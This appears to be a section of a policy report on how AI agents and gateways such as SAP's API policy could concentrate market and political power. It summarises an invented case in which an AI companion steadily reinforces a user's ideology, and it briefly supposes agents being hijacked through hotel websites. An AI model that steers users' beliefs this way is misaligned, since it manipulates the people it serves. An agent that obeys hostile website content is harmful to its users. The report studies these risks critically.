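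This case fits the theory poorly. A user can easily check a Slack search result, and nobody has to sign it, so under the theory Slack search should be a component with little power over orchestrators. But Slack had power because nobody else held the messages. Hydari and Muzaffar mention privileged access to data as a defence for component makers, but here it mattered more than accountability.

SAP, the German company whose software many large firms use for accounts, purchasing and stock, published a stricter API policy on 27 April 2026. The policy forbids AI systems to plan or carry out sequences of calls to SAP's software except by routes that SAP endorses (SAP, 2026). It sets the same condition for large-scale copying of data and bans any use of SAP's interfaces for competitive analysis. SAP may slow down, suspend or end the access of anyone who breaks the rules.

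SAP justifies the policy by citing the load and security risks that agents create. Its chief executive, Christian Klein, said that SAP has to slow an interface when it receives "millions of calls", according to ERP Today's *SAP API Policy Raises New Questions About ERP Integration and AI Access*. SAP (2026) told customers in a presentation that they could use any outside AI that connected through an endorsed design based on A2A or MCP, and promised to talk to them before restricting them. But ASUG, an association of SAP customers, reports that SAP won't assess whether other vendors' products comply, so customers have to ask those vendors.

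DSAG, the association of German-speaking SAP customers, objected within two days. Its *New SAP API Policy* (2026) accepts that SAP has legitimate security concerns but says the restrictions seem to go beyond what is technically necessary. DSAG wanted to know whether the policy would apply when contracts were renewed and whether SAP would introduce new charges. It also warned that the business models of some SAP partners could collapse. Forrester's *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* (2026) urges companies to push back and warns of a "pricing cliff" in 2027.

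Server load justifies limits on the number of calls, but those limits could apply equally to agents and ordinary programs. A better reason for SAP to single out agents is that an agent could make a series of wrong orders or payments. The ban on competitive analysis protects SAP's business more than its computers.

A charge could also favour SAP's own agents without excluding outside ones. Suppose an outside agent saves a company $2 on each purchase order and SAP's agent saves $1.60. If SAP charged 50 cents for every order an outside agent placed, the outside agent would save the company only $1.50. The company would then choose SAP's agent, even though the outside agent saves more before the charge.

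By October 2026 SAP was presenting itself as open to other firms' agents. *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule* (Tredger, 2026) reports that SAP has a gateway through which outside agents connect and a hub where customers can find and document them. Philipp Herzig, the chief technology officer, said the gateway ensured "full interoperability". The gateway also lets SAP monitor and limit its competitors' agents, so a company that holds business records may prefer a gateway to a ban.

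Agents might get around such gateways by operating software through its screens. Franzen (2026) reports in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that OpenAI designed GPT-6 Astra to do this without a dedicated connection to each application. SAP's policy covers programming interfaces and doesn't mention agents that click through its screens, although it forbids evading its controls by impersonation. An employer that depends on SAP for its accounts is unlikely to risk losing access to find out whether SAP allows such agents.

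### When a component can hold its ground

A tool with easily checked results can still earn money as long as it is clearly more accurate than a general model. Suppose each wrong invoice total costs $20 to correct. A specialist tool that gets 0.5% of 10,000 invoices wrong makes 50 errors, and a general model that gets 2% wrong makes 200. Using the specialist tool therefore saves $3,000, or 30 cents per invoice. If the general model's error rate falls to 0.6%, the saving falls to $200, or 2 cents per invoice. Hydari and Muzaffar note that Rossum, which built its business on reading such documents, became part of the purchasing-software company Coupa in May 2026.

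An audit platform has more protection, as long as the audit firm can't easily move its records. Like the famous shop in the earlier bargaining example, it would keep most of its customers without the agent. That protection may not last. Lawyers once reviewed documents for lawsuits by hand and now rely heavily on software, and automated advisers manage investments under existing regulation. Hydari and Muzaffar expect more tasks to become components as statistical checks improve and regulators accept them, and some to move back when failures reveal errors the checks missed.

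SAP is better protected than either, because agents have to write to its records as well as read them. A purchase order counts only once it is in the company's system, and replacing that system can take years. Customers can more easily replace legal search software whose results any lawyer can check. Hydari and Muzaffar advise makers of such software to work with several orchestrators and keep some direct customers, though their competitors can do the same.

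## From market power to political control

A hotel that pays an agent $4.50 per booking earns less, but its owner can still vote, publish and trade as before. People who worry about concentrated control of AI are usually worried about worse harms than high fees. The owner of a popular agent could take a margin on each sale, steer purchases, or filter the information users receive. The owner could also stop people or institutions from acting, for example by closing the account they get paid through.

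A firm that can charge for access could demand obedience instead of money. In the earlier bargaining example, the little-known shop is $4.50 per sale better off with the agent than without it, even after paying the fee. On 10,000 sales a year, that comes to $45,000. The agent's owner could threaten to cut the shop off unless it stopped supporting a new law, and the shop would refuse if it minded giving up that support more than losing $45,000 a year.

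Such a threat is stronger the more things people do through the agent and the fewer other ways they have to do them. French shopping sites get less than 5% of their visits from agents, so few people would change their politics to keep a shopping agent. Someone whose agent also handles their bank, doctor and tax office would have far more to lose. Political control also requires an owner willing to make the threat and a government that can't or won't prevent it.

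Technology companies have already excluded services and filtered information for reasons other than price. In January 2021, Apple and Google removed the social network Parler from their app stores and Amazon stopped hosting it, which took it offline for about a month. In February 2025, users found that xAI's assistant, Grok, had instructions to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the instructions.

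| Power | Documented | Still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a margin | Apple charges 15% to 30% on AI subscriptions sold in iPhone apps | Personal agents take a large commission from most shops |
| Steering purchases | Google favoured its own price-comparison service in search | An agent's owner secretly sends buyers to itself or a partner |
| Filtering information | Grok's instructions excluded criticism of its owner | A slanted agent changes the result of an election |
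| Stopping others from acting | Three companies took Parler offline, and Amazon blocks Muse | An agent's owner uses exclusion to make citizens or institutions obey |

### One agent for everything

The Open Markets Institute's *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, published in November 2026, warns that a few companies could use agents to gain political as well as commercial power. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) summarises the case. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have released personal agents since mid-2026. Citing *Dilemmas of Delegation*, a report by Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, Colville writes that these companies want to become a "universal digital intermediary". People would use one agent to shop, read the news, deal with government services and talk to their friends.

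Colville expects a dominant agent to charge merchants excessive commissions and favour partners and advertisers. It could also help sellers use personal data to set each customer's price. He adds that the agent's owner would influence what people learn about politics, and might use its control of essential services to coerce them.

His strongest evidence concerns distribution. He lists 29 Google products and 18 Microsoft products that could support each company's assistant, many of which steer people towards the company's other services. This supports his claim that the largest firms start with an advantage, but it doesn't establish that they will win. Meta AI's low use in Italy, despite its place in WhatsApp's search bar, is a reason for doubt. Six companies also launched agents within months of one another, which looks more like competition than monopoly.

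The political steps rest on incentives. Colville says commercial pressure "will almost certainly" push a dominant company towards harmful conduct, but only that the company "may end up" with control over essential services. He also accepts that the risks are lower where people can easily switch agents. *Is the DMA ready for agentic AI?*, a report on the EU's Digital Markets Act, likewise describes agents becoming gatekeepers and steering demand as the "more distant" risk. The more immediate risk, according to the report, is that existing platforms will hold back other firms' agents, as Amazon and Meta have done.

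The Ada Lovelace Institute has also examined whether the law would protect people who delegate to an assistant. MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025) says the law firm AWO provided the legal analysis. The resulting report, *The Regulation of Delegation*, concludes that the law of England and Wales gives "insufficient protection", according to Wiggin's *Advanced AI Assistants*.

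Tech Policy Press' *UK laws do not provide effective protection from chatbot harms* describes four invented cases that a report uses to test the law. In one, a user talks about politics with an AI companion that gradually reflects and reinforces an ideological stance, until the user's views become more intolerant. The case is a good test of the law, but it doesn't show how often this happens. It also isn't an example of political control by the companion's owner. A companion that agrees with everyone might push users further in whichever political direction they already lean, which could damage a democracy without giving the companion's owner any say over the outcome.

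There is better evidence that AI can change people's minds. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) draws on dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants in total. In short text conversations, AI systems could outperform human experts at persuading people. An owner who wanted to persuade users would therefore have a capable tool. We can't tell from the experiments how long the effect would last in a country where people also hear from friends, newspapers and rival assistants.

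An owner can also influence what people read by choosing sources. Sine (2026), in *Don't Let AI Become the Internet's Gatekeeper*, writes that AI companies' licensing deals with news organisations help some outlets appear prominently in answers. He proposes an open naming service through which any agent could find any business, as browsers find websites. Sine is an executive at GoDaddy, which sells website names and might profit from a similar business for agents. A naming service would help agents find a small newspaper, but they would still decide whether to quote it.

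### Why central coordination may become more efficient

Control could also become more centralised because central decisions work better. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025), a chapter for the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), starts from Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument against central planning. Hayek held that no planner could gather what people know about their own time and place, so the people with that knowledge should decide.

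The chapter's model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run cafés. Each works harder at improving the business if they expect to keep more of the benefit, which the three divide by the Shapley value. Let λ be the factor by which central direction of both cafés raises the return on a manager's extra effort. Let α be the share of that return, before the increase, that a manager could get without headquarters. Leaving out a term that is the same in both cases, the manager's incentive is proportional to λ/6 if headquarters owns the cafés and to 1/6 + α/2 if the managers do. Central ownership gives the stronger incentive when

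λ > 1 + 3α

If a manager could get 20% of the return alone, coordination has to raise it by more than 60%. Headquarters also has a stronger incentive when it owns the cafés, so central ownership can be more efficient even below this threshold.

Hayek's objection changes the result when only the manager knows what the neighbourhood likes and can't pass that knowledge on. Headquarters then gains nothing from owning the ovens, so the manager should own them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI turns more and more of this knowledge into data that headquarters can collect, so the formula applies again.

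AI also lets headquarters handle more information. With N cafés, of which headquarters can process only K at a time, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

For 100 cafés and α = 0.2, λ must exceed 4.8 if headquarters can process 25 of them, but only 1.2 if it can process all 100.

The early evidence comes mostly from retailing before modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used an expert system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to give away samples. Walmart connected its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store stocked. The four largest US retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite research that links concentration across industries to spending on information technology, but they warn that past trends may not predict the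 effects of more powerful AI. In one test of a modern model, Anthropic let it run a small shop, which lost money.

They expect some decisions to remain local, because AI copes poorly with rare cases, signals take time to travel, and the law or the public may require a human judge or doctor. Hotels would also keep some independence because, unlike Walmart's store managers, they own what they run, so a booking agent can coordinate them but can't give them orders. The model therefore gives a reason to expect large hubs, but no reason to expect that there will be only one or that an agent's maker will run it.

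The chapter identifies several routes from economic to political power. Large firms can lobby, and those that handle information can influence public debate. If AI makes education seem less worthwhile, people may also become less able to take part in politics. The evidence is strongest for lobbying. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite a 2014 study by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, which found that US policy follows the preferences of economic elites and organised interests more closely than those of average citizens. An agent's owner could therefore gain political influence by spending its profits on lobbying, without slanting the agent's answers.

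### The case for a few gateways

Concentration can make AI easier to supervise. If attackers found a way to hijack agents through hotel websites, a regulator could reach more than 84% of users by contacting OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Hundreds of small companies would be harder to contact, and some might have no security staff. *The DMA Compliance Trap* (Năsulea, 2026) makes a related argument against opening Android's AI features to everyone. It argues that the EU's demand for openness conflicts with the EU's own rules on security and privacy, and favors granting access in tiers.

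A single gateway can also expose everyone to the same failure at once. Suppose each agent's maker has a 1% chance per year of an attack that hijacks all its users' agents. With one maker, there is a 1% chance that everyone is hit. With ten equal makers whose failures are independent, the chance of at least one attack is nearly 10%, but each attack reaches only a tenth of users. In both cases, an average of 1% of users are hit each year. A large company with better security would lower that average, but would still leave a small chance of everyone being hit, which ten independent makers would almost certainly avoid. In practice, the ten makers might all rent the same model, and their agents would then share its weaknesses.

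Victims may also find it easier to get redress from a large orchestrator. Moody (2026) reports that a Munich court issued a temporary injunction against Google after its AI search summaries falsely connected two publishers to scams. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements because none of the linked pages made those connections. The publishers had one well-known company to sue. But a powerful company can use its contracts to avoid blame. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems.

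Competition may restrain the owners too. The OECD finds that prices for large language models have fallen and that the lead in capabilities has repeatedly changed hands, although it still sees structural risks to competition. ICLE, an American law and economics centre, describes intense rivalry among assistants. ChatGPT's share of users fell below half within months, so people switch when another assistant looks better.

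But users can only react to faults they notice. A user will soon drop an agent that books the wrong hotel, but may never learn that it left out an unfavourable article about the company that owns it. SCL's *When AI Acts* reports that Britain's competition regulator worries that people may become less able to question an agent's decisions as they rely on it more. If that happens, competition will restrain commissions and clumsy service better than it restrains political bias. An earlier Open Markets Institute report, Sally Hubbard's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, proposes that agents should either work for their users or make clear that they work for a company. Such a rule would need outside audits, since users can't check for missing articles.

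### One order to one company

In June 2026 the US government used a gateway to cut off access to AI. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They didn't return until 1 July, and any product built on them had to use something else in the meantime. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice, even though an executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

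The order was effective because Anthropic runs the models on computers it controls and can stop serving everyone at once. Regulators would want a provider to be able to do this in an emergency. But US officials could issue the same order for political reasons, and people outside the United States have little influence over them. Anthropic's withdrawal shows that an AI gateway can already be used to exclude users, and that a government can make that decision instead of the gateway's owner.

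Governments can also force gateways open, as the European Commission did with WhatsApp, though that took six months. A company that tried to coerce citizens through its agent would risk similar intervention, unless the government shared its aims. Colville allows for this possibility in his warning about political power, where he includes "states with influence over" the companies among those who might control agents.

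All six companies on Colville's list are American. A European ministry that had accounts with three of them would be protected if one went bankrupt or raised its prices, but all three would have to obey an American export order. Competition can therefore spread power among companies without reducing one government's power over all of them.

*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) recommends broad public access to computing power and independent models, open technical standards, and rules to stop platforms from shutting out competitors. People could then run agents on models that no platform owns. If they downloaded the models, no company could withdraw them, and a government would have to find every copy to remove them. That would protect a newspaper or an opposition party from being cut off, but nobody could switch off a dangerous model within a day either.
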